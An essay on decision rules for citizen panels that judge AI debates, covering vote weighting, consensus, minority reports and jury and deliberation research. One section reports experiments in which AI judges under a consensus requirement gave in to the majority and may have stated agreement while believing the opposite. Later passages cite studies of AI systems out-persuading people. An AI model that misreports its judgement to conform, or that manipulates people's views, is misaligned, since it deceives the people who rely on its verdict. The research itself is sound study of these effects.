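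Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, this weighted majority always chooses the option with the higher total of f. This is because each person's weight equals what they stand to gain or lose, so the side with more weight has more at stake. Organisers still need a vote because the weights measure how much a choice matters to people, not which option they prefer. For example, organisers might know that turbines matter a great deal to a herder without knowing whether she would accept compensation.

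The weights needed can be very large. If all 400 herders opposed turbines and all 19,600 other residents wanted them, each herder would need more than 49 times a neighbour's stake for the herders to win. If the other residents split 60 to 40 for wind power, the figure would be 9.8. Weighting also can't help the herders on a panel if the lottery seats none of them, because they would have no votes to weight.

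Influence in a small group is not always proportional to voting weight either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a person with one vote facing three people with two votes each. Any two of the three have the four votes needed for a majority, and the person with one vote can never affect the result. They consider the problem minor in large electorates, but a panel of 12 could have it.

Defining a stake is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of social justice to settle this, so that voting promotes justice. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should reflect stakes but object that people disagree about justice and should be able to vote on it. Building one theory into the weights would decide the matter for them. Angell and Huseby would measure stakes only by how much a decision affects each person's interests.

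They also object that someone whom a decision barely affects could receive a large weight only because they are unjustly badly off. That seems to misread the formula, which gives such a person a weight near zero unless the priority for the badly off is extreme. Their objection about disagreement is stronger, but it partly applies to their own proposal. In the grazing debate, the panel has to decide how much a way of life matters compared with cheaper electricity, and anyone who sets a herder's weight at 50 or at 5 has already answered much of that question.

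Angell and Huseby argue that neither version necessarily favors rich people, who have more property at stake, because money is a poor measure of interests. In their example, a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional lifestyle may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. This supports the herders' claim to extra weight. But Angell and Huseby concede that officials would struggle to collect the necessary data and might have to intrude on people's privacy to get it.

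The theorem fits an AI debate in that it compares options two at a time, and the debate offers exactly two. Its assumption that people vote for their own interests fits less well, because organisers would presumably ask panel members what the AI system should do for everyone. If a retired teacher votes for grazing because she thinks it is fair, her vote does not reflect a personal stake, and it is unclear why her judgment should count for less than a herder's.

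Organisers could publish the weight at which the result would change instead of choosing one themselves. If the herders all opposed turbines and the other members split 60 to 40 in favour, the verdict could state that wind power wins unless a herder has about ten times as much at stake as a neighbour. People could then argue about whether herders do have that much at stake. The organisers would still need a rule for what the AI system does in the meantime.

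## Consensus rules and the pressure on dissenters

Under a consensus rule, one herder who could not accept "wind power first" could block it without allies, extra voting weight or a separate ballot. But she would have to keep objecting while 39 other people waited to finish.

How well the rule protects herders depends on how often people in her position give way. Suppose every herder on the panel opposes the turbines and everyone else supports them. If there are h herders and each has probability g of giving way, independently of the others, at least one holds out with probability

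1 − gʰ

| Each herder's chance of giving way | 1 herder | 2 herders | 4 herders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 59% |

Real herders would influence one another. Holding out is easier when someone else agrees with you, and if one of two herders gives way, the other loses that support.

The other 38 members have the same veto. If each of them had a 5% chance of insisting on wind power to the end, "grazing first" would pass only 14% of the time (0.95³⁸). On a panel of this size, hardly any answer can pass unless some people give way, so the rule itself puts pressure on dissenters.

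### Who speaks when everyone must agree

A majority that needs a herder's agreement has a reason to listen to her. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether a unanimity rule helps women in this way when they are outnumbered. They put 470 people into 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women, and rolled dice to assign each group majority rule or unanimity. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that members would earn later in the session, then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long they spoke.

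If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the time. The table shows the average shares in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

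Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than the men around her. Under unanimity, her share of the talk rose by more than a third, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. With two women, the gap fell only from 5.6 points to 4.0, though it also stopped being significant. Each combination of rule and gender mix had six to ten groups, so the individual figures are rough. The overall pattern held when Karpowitz and colleagues analysed all the mixed groups together and controlled for members' views on redistribution.

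Unanimity also strengthened outnumbered men. A lone man among four women spoke for 18.3% of the time under majority rule, close to an equal share of 20%, and for 28.9% under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that outnumbered women took the rule to mean that they should contribute something, while outnumbered men took it as an invitation to contribute as much as they could. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a consensus rule on a citizen panel might help a confident wind engineer outnumbered by supporters of grazing more than a shy herder outnumbered by supporters of turbines.

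After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Among groups with one or two women, a woman came first or tied for first in two of 16 groups (13%) under majority rule and four of 16 (25%) under unanimity.

In a follow-up, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant used the same recordings to study interruptions. They counted an interruption as positive if it supported the speaker and negative if it objected or changed the subject. In majority-rule groups with only one woman, about 70% of men's positive or negative interruptions of her were negative. Under unanimity, the balance was much friendlier, and lone women heard supportive remarks about four times as often. Women who received a more negative mix of interruptions also got fewer votes as the most influential member, even after the researchers accounted for how often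 the women had spoken.

### What outnumbered members bring up

Extra speaking time would help herders most if they used it to mention the bad winters. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy, subjects that women raise more often than men in surveys. In groups where men outnumbered women, 13% of the women mentioned children under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. A woman was the first to raise one of the four subjects in about one of the 16 such groups under majority rule and five of the 16 under unanimity.

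This is encouraging for a community that might lose because nobody hears its side, but less so for one that the panel hears and outvotes. Men in the unanimous groups did not take up these subjects noticeably more. Groups with few women set a somewhat higher minimum income under unanimity, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. Under majority rule, talking about these subjects even seemed to backfire, because groups made less generous decisions when outnumbered women emphasised these subjects more relative to money matters.

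Mendelberg and colleagues did not tell the groups what would happen if they failed to agree, so nobody could judge how useful a veto was. Herders on a panel would know the default outcome, and so would anyone hoping to keep it. In *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Karpowitz and Mendelberg acknowledge that a consensus rule can slow decisions and favour people who strongly prefer the status quo.

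The experiments differ from a citizen panel in other ways. All the participants were non-Hispanic white Americans, and their discussions had no facilitator and lasted 25 minutes on average. Race, ethnicity and class might work differently, and the essay leaves them for later research. A herder may also be one of eight people at her table instead of one of five.

### AI judges under pressure to agree

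Members of a minority may speak more and still give in to the majority. Karpowitz and colleagues note that unanimity may also push minorities to go along with the group in the end, but they measured participation and influence, not whose preferences won. The closest evidence on vote changes in debate comes from AI judges.

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues built panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave two judges the same belief about a scientific topic, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer, and gave the third the opposing belief. The judges read a debate on a narrower claim, answered individually, and then exchanged arguments over three rounds.

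When the judges did not have to agree, those in the minority after the debate changed their answers in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the instructions required consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The requirement more than doubled how often minority judges changed their answers, but did not make majority judges more likely to change theirs.

Forced consensus also made the panels less accurate. The majority answer was right in 48.96% of the 386 panels before discussion, and the panels' decisions were right in 44.04% after it, a net loss of 19 correct verdicts. Nearly all of the loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief.

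The scoring may exaggerate this harm. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 16 panels (4.1%) did. If all 16 had a correct majority before discussion, deadlock would account for most of the net loss. In a debate about values, reporting that the panel could not agree may be accurate and need not count as an error.

The final question also makes it hard to tell whether the outnumbered judges had changed their minds. The judges were told that they should now agree and were asked what the agreement between all of them was. A judge could report the majority's answer as the panel's agreement while still believing the opposite, roughly as a herder does when she stops objecting so that the meeting can end.

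### People who vote without discussion

Carro and colleagues had human judges discuss the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes and then answer individually, so they did not test forced consensus on people. Reading the debate had raised the judges' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the gain was not statistically significant. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. About one judge in ten changed their answer, in almost equal numbers towards and away from the truth.

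Voting without discussion raised accuracy the most. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three afterwards and took the majority of the answers they had given before any discussion. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by stated confidence. But simple voting reached the same final accuracy as discussion, and its gain was larger mainly because those groups started lower.

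All of these questions had factual answers. Confidence was a useful guide to who was right, so it made sense to give confident people more weight. But there may be no right answer to how much a way of life is worth, and weighting by confidence could then favour people who are used to being listened to.

### Why the two sets of experiments differ

A unanimity rule helped outnumbered women speak, but a consensus requirement made outnumbered AI judges give in. Both effects could occur on the same panel. For example, a herder might get twice as much time to explain the bad winters because the others need her agreement, then give in on the last afternoon.

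The minorities also differed in kind, since the women were outnumbered as women, whatever they thought about redistribution, while the AI judges were outnumbered because of a belief the researchers had assigned to them. A herder who opposes turbines would be outnumbered both as a herder and as an opponent. She might hold out longer than a judge with an assigned belief, because she knows the subject first-hand and will have to face other herders afterwards. But she might also find it harder to object if the rest of the panel already sees her as an outsider.

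The AI judges may also have been unusually easy to persuade. They were told to answer from their assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues admit that a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory. The three judges were also copies of one model, so they shared the same habits of reasoning.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven that mixed models and demographic personas and did not have to agree. Outnumbered judges switched in 11.1% of cases when their assigned belief was true and in 27.8% when it was false. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so it is unclear which helped. They did not try forced consensus on mixed panels.

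An experiment with people could connect the two kinds of evidence. Organisers could show an AI debate about values to small panels, each with one or two outnumbered members, and require half of the panels to reach consensus. Each person would answer privately before the discussion, vote at the end, and answer privately again a week later. Someone who voted with the majority and then returned to their first answer probably gave way without being convinced.

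### What juries do with dissenters

In 2016 a Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he received a life sentence. Forty-eight other states would have required all 12 jurors to agree. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious crime.

The Court relied mainly on the historical meaning of a jury trial, but Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion also described the origin of Louisiana's rule. Delegates to an 1898 convention wanted to preserve white supremacy and knew they could not openly bar Black citizens from juries. They let nine of the 12 jurors decide a case, so that a few Black jurors could serve without affecting the verdict. (The state later raised the number to ten.) Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, compared non-unanimous verdicts to a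 back-door way of striking Black jurors. The two herders who lose 38 to 2 are in much the same position as those jurors.

Gorsuch also mentioned research suggesting that unanimity makes deliberation more thorough and open-minded. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 12-person mock juries, each of which needed 12, ten or eight votes for a verdict. Juries that needed fewer votes tended to stop soon after they had enough, and members of small factions spoke less. For *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2006), Diamond, Rose and Murphy watched recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could decide a case. Jurors knew how many votes they needed, and some majorities disregarded a holdout once they had enough votes.

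A unanimity rule gives the majority a reason to engage with dissenters, but it doesn't stop dissenters from giving way. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analyzes answers from nearly 3,500 jurors in American felony trials. More than a third said privately that they would have decided the case differently if it had been entirely up to them, yet only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict. Some of these jurors may have accepted a reasonable compromise, but the figures suggest that jurors who disagree with a verdict often vote for it anyway.

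### Secret first ballots

A panel that uses a consensus rule can ask every member to write down an answer after the debate and before the panel's discussion begins. If the first ballot is 34 to 6 and the last is 40 to 0, at least six people changed their answers during the discussion. The organisers can then ask them in private whether a new argument persuaded them or they were tired of holding up the decision. This requires ballots that only the organisers can trace to individual members.

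Dissenters also learn from the first ballot whether anyone shares their view. A herder who learns that five other people agree with her may find it easier to speak than one who thinks she is alone. But if the count is 39 to 1, everyone will guess who the lone dissenter is. Organisers could agree beforehand to publish exact figures only when at least three people are on the smaller side.

The final ballot should be secret too, but secrecy helps less if the panel keeps voting until everyone agrees. If a dissenter has a 20% chance of giving way at each ballot, she has a 67% chance of giving way by the fifth. Setting the number of ballots in advance, at two for example, would keep the majority from winning by repeating the vote.

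Dissenters could also meet separately before the full discussion. In the SSRC essay, Karpowitz and Mendelberg pass on a suggestion that disadvantaged people may benefit from talking among themselves first. The herders could use such a meeting to work out which objections they share and who will explain the bad winters.

### Blocking without giving reasons

A right to block a decision protects dissenters less if they have to win an argument before using it. A herder may be certain that wind turbines would end her family's way of life but be unable to answer an engineer's questions about wind speeds. If she can block the decision without giving reasons, the others cannot wear her down by rejecting one reason after another.

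The drawback is that the panel can't respond to an objection it hasn't heard. If the herder worries only about access to the hills in icy years, a guarantee of access might satisfy her, but nobody will think to offer one. A facilitator could invite written reasons, read them out anonymously, and count the block whether or not a reason is given.

Letting members block without giving reasons also protects those with worse motives, such as an ally of the wind company who wants to stop "grazing first". Organisers could require three people to block together, but two herders would again need an ally. They could let only herders block without giving reasons, but the herders on the panel would then hold a power that the other herders never gave them.

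### Asking what members can live with

Facilitators often replace yes-or-no votes with a scale. One version used in Australia runs from "love it" through "like it", "live with it" and "lament it" to "loathe it". An answer has consensus if nobody chooses either of the last two.

For an AI debate, members could rate both answers separately. Suppose 28 of the 40 prefer wind power, but all of them could live with putting grazing first. The other 12 prefer grazing, and the two herders among them loathe putting wind power first. Only "grazing first" has consensus, although most of the panel would have voted against it. The scale records how strongly the herders object to putting wind power first, which a count of 28 to 12 leaves out. If both answers have consensus, the panel can choose between them by majority vote.

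However, members can exploit the scale by exaggerating their objections. Someone who mildly prefers wind power can block "grazing first" by claiming to loathe it. Pressure is also hardest to see in the middle of the scale. A herder who marks "live with it" on the last afternoon may find the turbines tolerable, or she may want the argument to stop. Reporting how many members chose each level would at least show readers whether members favored the consensus or accepted it grudgingly.

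### Ending a deadlock

In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court approved instructing the minority on a divided jury to ask themselves whether their doubts were reasonable when so many others did not share them. Critics object that this singles out the jurors already under the most pressure. A facilitator who wants a panel to try again to reach agreement should make the same request of everyone, for example by asking each member what would make the other answer acceptable.

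In English criminal courts, the jury must first try to agree unanimously, but after at least two hours the judge may accept a verdict supported by 10 of the 12 jurors. A citizen panel could similarly move from consensus to an 80% rule on its last day. This would prevent one stubborn member from blocking a decision, but a majority that knew about the change could wait for it, so in the 38 to 2 case the herders would have a veto only until the last day.

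The veto only works if organisers accept "no answer passed" as a legitimate verdict and say before the debate what the AI system will do in that case. They should also tell members that ending in disagreement is not a failure, because a member who believes her "no" will waste everyone's weekends on the panel has a strong reason to withdraw it.

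## Minority reports

A herder who is outvoted can still put her reasons in a minority report. The report can't block the panel's decision, so the other 39 members have less reason to pressure her to give in, and she can stop arguing without pretending to agree.

### Who may write one

newDemocracy's *UNDEF Handbook* (2018), a guide to citizen panels produced with the United Nations Democracy Fund, describes the usual procedure. At the final meeting, the facilitator goes through the draft recommendations and asks who can't live with each one. Those with enough support, commonly 80%, go into the panel's report. If one falls short but its supporters think the decision maker should see it, they can put it in a minority report, which has to state that it fell short. At least 10% of the members should support each point, because newDemocracy doesn't want the report to be "a one-person exercise".

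On a panel of 40, the 10% rule requires four signatures. A fair lottery would seat four or more herders only about once in 120 draws, so they would nearly always need other members to sign. Two herders who lost a vote 38 to 2 would need signatures from two members of the majority. The rule therefore silences herders when they have no other way to object. Organisers could let any member of the affected community write a report alone, with a two-page limit so that one stubborn author can't obscure the verdict.

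Under an 80% rule, a "minority" report can also present the view of most of the panel. If 28 of 40 members (70%) support grazing, their answer goes in the minority report. The handbook covers proposals that failed but does not cover objections to proposals that passed. This omission matters little for an AI debate with two fixed answers, because arguments for the losing answer are also arguments against the winning one.

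The handbook places minority reports near the end of the last meeting, just before the panel finalises its own report. By then the dissenters are tired and short of time. They would do better to start writing after a first secret ballot, while they can still show the others a draft. The handbook doesn't mention a reply from the majority, but a short one would show readers whether the panel understood the dissent. Suppose the herders write that they need the hills in icy winters. The majority might accept this and still prefer cheap power, or it might answer about summer grazing, which would show that it had missed the point.

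### What the authority has to do with it

In its *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, the OECD asks the authority that convenes a panel to commit publicly to responding to the panel's recommendations or acting on them. The principles don't mention minority reports, so an authority could follow all of them without ever answering one. newDemocracy wants decision makers to explain in depth what they will do about each recommendation, but it treats a minority report as useful information, not a substitute for a recommendation.

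Other guidance on minority reports is favourable but brief. The British charity Involve's *Collective decision making*, part of a set of standards for citizens' assemblies, lists a minority report "where relevant". Carson and Schecter strongly encourage minority reports when a panel can't agree, because they convey nuance that would otherwise be lost.

An AI company or regulator that convened a panel could go further and promise to answer every point in a minority report in writing within, say, three months. It would not have to agree with any of the points, but someone would have to read the report and give reasons, which most dissenters cannot count on now.

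### The French convention on the end of life

The fullest published dissent by a citizens' assembly comes from France, where 184 citizens chosen by lottery met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. The prime minister had asked them whether the country's rules on care for dying people needed to change. CESE, the state advisory council that ran the convention, reported in its *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) that 75.6% of those voting wanted to legalise assisted dying and 23.2% opposed it.

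About halfway through the convention, members formed groups according to their opinions, and each group worked on its own text over many sessions. In the final report, CESE printed seven arguments for legalisation and then five against. Some of the five also serve as warnings in case the law changed anyway. The report also contains statements by the different opinion groups, starting with the opponents' three-page statement.

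The opponents thought France should first apply its existing law, from 2016, which lets doctors sedate some dying patients until death. Many patients and doctors don't know what that law allows, and palliative care is hard to get in parts of the country. The opponents feared that disabled and dependent people would come under pressure to ask for death, and that carers would leave the profession. They also predicted that any conditions in a new law would gradually be dropped, because people who didn't meet them would challenge them as discriminatory. The statement lists what moved some members towards this view, including testimony from carers who refused to end a life and arguments from the other side that sounded like campaigning.

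CESE reports on its website that 92% adopted the convention's report. If the same people voted both times, about two thirds of those who opposed assisted dying must have voted for a report that recommended it. They could vote for it because it included their own arguments. This is the best evidence that recording dissent makes it easier to agree on a common text, though it comes from one assembly that had an unusual amount of time and staff.

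It is harder to tell whether the dissent changed anything afterwards. The National Assembly gave final approval to an assisted dying law in July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026). The law is limited to adults with a serious and incurable illness and lets health workers refuse to take part. In February, deputies had also voted to make it an offence to incite someone to seek an assisted death, according to franceinfo's *Les députés valident le délit d'entrave au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026).

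Although the dissenters plainly lost on their main point, these provisions match some of their worries. That doesn't prove the dissenters influenced the bill. In the convention, 78% of members wanted carers to have the right to refuse, so most supporters of assisted dying must have wanted it too. Many deputies opposed the bill and could have thought of an incitement offence without reading the convention's report.

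It is not yet known whether the opponents were right that the conditions on access would be loosened, but France can now check. Their prediction is in a dated text, which they can cite if parliament or the courts widen access step by step over the next decade, and which their critics can cite if the conditions hold.

Other assemblies publish only vote counts. Ireland's assembly on abortion reported how its members voted on each question, including the 64% who wanted abortion available without a woman having to give a reason. A government can learn from such a count how many people disagreed, but not what would have satisfied them. In South Australia, supporters of the nuclear waste plan wrote the minority report, but the plan still lapsed.

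### What happens to judges' dissents

Courts have published dissents for much longer than assemblies have. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway carriages by race, and Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented alone. The Court ruled against segregation in public schools in 1954, 58 years later. Harlan's dissent is now far more admired than the ruling, but it did not help Homer Plessy, who had been arrested for sitting in a carriage reserved for white people.

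A dissent can work much faster when it is addressed to someone who can act on it. In 2007, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to sue her employer for paying her less than men. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent called on Congress to correct the law, which it did in January 2009.

Dissents also affect decisions before publication, because justices circulate drafts. In a 2010 lecture on dissenting opinions, Ginsburg said that a strong dissent makes the justice writing for the majority refine and clarify the opinion. She recalled once drafting a dissent for herself and one colleague that won over enough other justices to become the opinion of the Court. This is a good reason to let a panel's dissenters show their draft to the other members before the final ballot.

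Most dissents have no such history as these famous cases. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, Landes and Posner found that judges on US federal appeals courts rarely cite dissents. They also found that majority opinions are longer when a judge dissents, which suggests that the majority at least responds to the dissent.

A citizen panel's dissent is less likely than a judge's to influence a later decision. The Supreme Court still exists when a similar case comes up decades later, and lawyers can ask it to reconsider, but a citizen panel disbands after its last meeting. Unless the organisers have decided who will keep the minority report and when somebody must review it, even a dissent that turns out to be right may go unread.

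### What can go wrong

Minority reports might harden the camps they describe. Members who know they can publish their own text have less need to look for one that everybody can accept, and those who have spent several weekends with like-minded people may find it awkward to leave the group. In the French convention, opposition to assisted dying rose from 19% in an earlier vote, reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin de vie*, to 23% at the end. That is weak evidence of hardening, since 17 of the 184 members missed the earlier vote and some people may have been persuaded. The objection matters less for an AI debate, because the panel can't write a compromise.

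A published dissent may also make the public less willing to accept a verdict. Zink, Spriggs and Scott showed people descriptions of Supreme Court decisions with majorities of different sizes (*Courting the Public*, 2009). People were more willing to accept unanimous decisions, even ones that went against their own politics. A government that wants the public to accept turbines in the hills therefore has reason to prefer a verdict with no dissent. But if the panel was divided, the extra acceptance would rest on a false impression. newDemocracy's reason for recording minority views is that a report should accurately reflect the view of the room.

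A minority report is most likely to fail by going unread. It may even do harm, because the wind company can cite it as proof that the herders had their say. For herders who were heard and outvoted, it is a poor substitute for a veto, and organisers shouldn't use it to justify refusing them one.

### A community with no seat

Only panel members who lost the vote can write a minority report, and the lottery will often select no herders. If the panel votes 28 to 12 for grazing, the 12 supporters of wind power write the report, even if the herders have something to add. If a panel with no herders votes 36 to 4 for turbines, the four dissenters may write about birds or the view rather than grazing.

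Sometimes an outsider speaks up for the people affected. In Plessy v. Ferguson, Justice Harlan, a former slaveholder from Kentucky, sided with Plessy, who was of mixed race, on a Court with no Black justices. But a community can't count on having such an ally, or choose what he says. In the same dissent, Harlan contrasted Black citizens with Chinese people, whom he described as a race so different that the country did not let them become citizens. In France, opponents of assisted dying wrote about the risk to disabled people, but disabled people as a group did not choose these opponents to speak for them, and many disabled people may disagree with what they wrote.

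A better remedy is a statement by the affected community itself, which the organisers attach to the verdict whether or not the community had members on the panel. Canadian law similarly requires judges, when passing sentence, to consider a written statement made on behalf of a community that the crime has harmed.

The Canadian statement comes before the decision. For an AI debate, the organisers could instead ask for a statement after the panel has given its provisional verdict and reasons, so that the herders could respond to them. The organisers would send the transcript and the reasons to all 400 herders and give them three weeks to answer. The panel would read the herders' statement and vote once more, and the organisers would publish the statement whatever the result.

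A single spokesperson could hide a disagreement among the herders, so any 20 of them could submit a statement, and the organisers would print the number of signatures. A community split 70 to 30 might then produce one statement with 280 names and another with 120. The organisers would need a list of herders, as they would for a separate ballot, but mistakes in it would do less harm because a statement carries no votes. For the same reason, they could be generous about who submits statements, and let poor households attach one about their electricity bills. All this would add little more than postage and a few weeks' delay.

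### Letting an AI system write for the whole group

Another approach is to work the dissent into the main text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the draft with the best predicted support. The members then criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

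Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues compared the texts and found that successful statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while still respecting the majority's position.

On the grazing panel, a herder's criticism might turn "the region should build on the hills" into "the region should build on the hills, while recognising that herds need them in icy winters". Everyone who reads the verdict will read that clause, whereas many will skip an appendix. But the sentence still recommends the turbines and doesn't show that both herders voted no, so their defeat can look like agreement. The system also did not check facts, and it could respond only to the people taking part, so it could not include criticism from herders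 without a seat.

*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), keeps disagreements visible by using a language model to write several statements instead of one. The method chooses them so that any large enough group with a shared view should have a statement that represents it. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt that the five resulting statements represented them mostly or perfectly. But with five statements, a group must make up a fifth of the participants to be entitled to one. Herders who made up 2% would be entitled to a statement only if the method produced fifty.

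An AI system could still help with the writing. Two herders with one evening to write could dictate their reasons and have a model turn them into two clear pages, as long as they approved the final wording. The debater that argued for grazing would be a poor choice for this job, because it may repeat the arguments it chose to win the debate and leave out the herders' own.

### What to put in a report on an AI debate

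Herders who lost by 38 votes to 2 could give the authority a specific objection to answer, which would be harder to ignore than a general complaint about the verdict.

| Part of the report | What the herders could write |
|---|---|
| The argument that failed | Our animals need the hills when ice closes the other pasture. The debater for wind power said we could buy feed. Neither debater gave the price or said how it would reach the herds. |
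| The vote by group | Herders voted 2 to 0 against the turbines. Everyone else voted 38 to 0 in favour. |
| The consequence we fear | After one bad winter, families will have to sell so many animals that they can't rebuild their herds. |
| The condition for reopening the question | Ice closes the other pasture for a month, and herders lose more than a tenth of their animals. |

A minority report should cite the debate transcript when it describes the argument that failed, because the transcript shows where a point came up and how the other side answered it. Later readers can then tell an argument the panel rejected from one that neither debater made.

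Publishing the vote by group conflicts with the secret ballot. If a panel has two herders, a herder vote of "2 to 0" reveals how both voted. The organisers should print the herders' vote only if both agree, or if they can combine the ballots of several panels.

The condition for reopening the verdict needs the most thought. A review after a fixed period could come before the first icy winter. If one winter in five is icy, the chance that three winters pass without an icy one is 0.8³, or 51%. About half the time, then, reviewers would find after three years that the herds had managed well without the hills, and would wrongly confirm the verdict. Tying the review to the first icy winter avoids this mistake.

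The herders have to lose a tenth of their animals before anyone looks at the question again, and by then the turbines will be standing. They would be safer with a condition that takes effect earlier, such as a set thickness of ice on the other pasture in November. The report should name the office that will measure the ice, and the authority should agree beforehand to pause any further building until a new panel has met.

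## One AI debate judged under each rule

To make the protections easier to compare, this section applies them all to one invented debate. Two AI systems debate whether an AI model may learn from public recordings of a small language community's ceremonies. The community makes up 2% of the population, and a panel of 50 citizens judges the debate. After hearing the debate, 60% of people outside the community would vote yes, compared with 10% of its members.

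The debater for yes points out that anyone can already listen to the recordings, and says a model trained on them could help people learn the language. The debater for no replies that people singing at a funeral agreed, at most, to let someone record them, not to let a machine imitate them.

Similar disputes already exist. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with two organisations that support endangered languages, describes how Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada. Meta used scraped recordings, apparently against the supplier's terms, and released the systems without telling the people whose voices it had used. Pine reports that communities fear such tools will be used to impersonate members who have died. Pine also warns that sellers exaggerate the benefits, because almost no AI technology can yet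 work as well in an Indigenous language as in English. A debate could help a panel check that last point.

The result under each rule depends on whether training is forbidden until a panel allows it or continues until a panel stops it. Both defaults are realistic. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists options that range from requiring a licence in all cases to a broad exception for data mining. The Australian government has ruled out copyright exemptions for AI, but Morrow (2026) warns in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that much First Nations cultural knowledge is not protected by copyright. A developer there might therefore need permission to train on a pop song but not on a ceremony.

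### Counting the votes

Under majority rule, an answer needs 26 of the 50 votes, and a tie leaves the default in place. If organisers draw the panel by a plain lottery, the chance that any one seat produces a yes vote is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.59. Yes therefore gets 29.5 votes on average. If members make up their minds independently, the chance that it gets at least 26 is

Σ C(50, k) × 0.59ᵏ × 0.41⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 26 to k = 50

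where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 50. This comes to 87%.

With five seats reserved for the community, the other 45 members cast 27 yes votes on average and the five cast 0.5. The average total falls to 27.5, and the chance that yes passes falls to 73%. With ten reserved seats, the average total is 25 and the chance is 44%.

If training is already under way, supporters need only a tie to keep it going. It then continues 92% of the time under a plain lottery, 81% with five reserved seats and 56% with ten.

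Software can make a more detailed forecast of this kind. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for questions on which people who label data disagree. A developer allocates jury seats to people with chosen characteristics, and the system draws many such juries and predicts how each member would decide. This would replace the single figure of 10% with a separate estimate for each member of the community. But a community this small might supply too few people to train the system on, and someone would still have to choose how many seats it gets.

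### Two and a half changed minds

The five community members' own votes lower the expected yes vote by two, and what they say to the other 45 judges could lower it further. If support among those 45 fell from 60% to 54.4%, the equivalent of two and a half people changing their minds, the expected yes vote would be 25, an even split. The chance of a yes would fall from 73% to about 44%, as much as if another five seats were reserved.

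Persuasion matters even more if the organisers weight the ballots to cancel the extra seats, as a pollster would. Yes then wins whenever at least 23 of the other 45 judges support it, no matter how the five community members vote. This happens 91% of the time, or about 73% if support among the 45 falls by 5.6 points.

It is uncertain whether five people could have that much influence. The Australian and Bulgarian polls found effects of contact with a minority, but on attitude scores rather than votes. Most research on AI persuasion has the same limitation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader about a British policy question. Elite human debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI systems raised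 it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers also reported a measure closer to a vote, the share of people who initially opposed a policy but supported it after a conversation. This was 48% after talking to an AI system and 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. If a panel could shift that easily, 5.6 points would be a small change. But each participant heard only one side, and an opposing debater would presumably cancel part of the effect.

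Large individual changes can also leave the count and the verdict the same, for example if five judges switch to yes and five switch to no. *DeliberationBench (2026)* analysed 4,088 conversations between people and AI models about policy. On a scale from 0 to 10, views moved by an average of 0.94 on questions about US politics and 1.30 on questions about generative AI. Those averages include movement in both directions.

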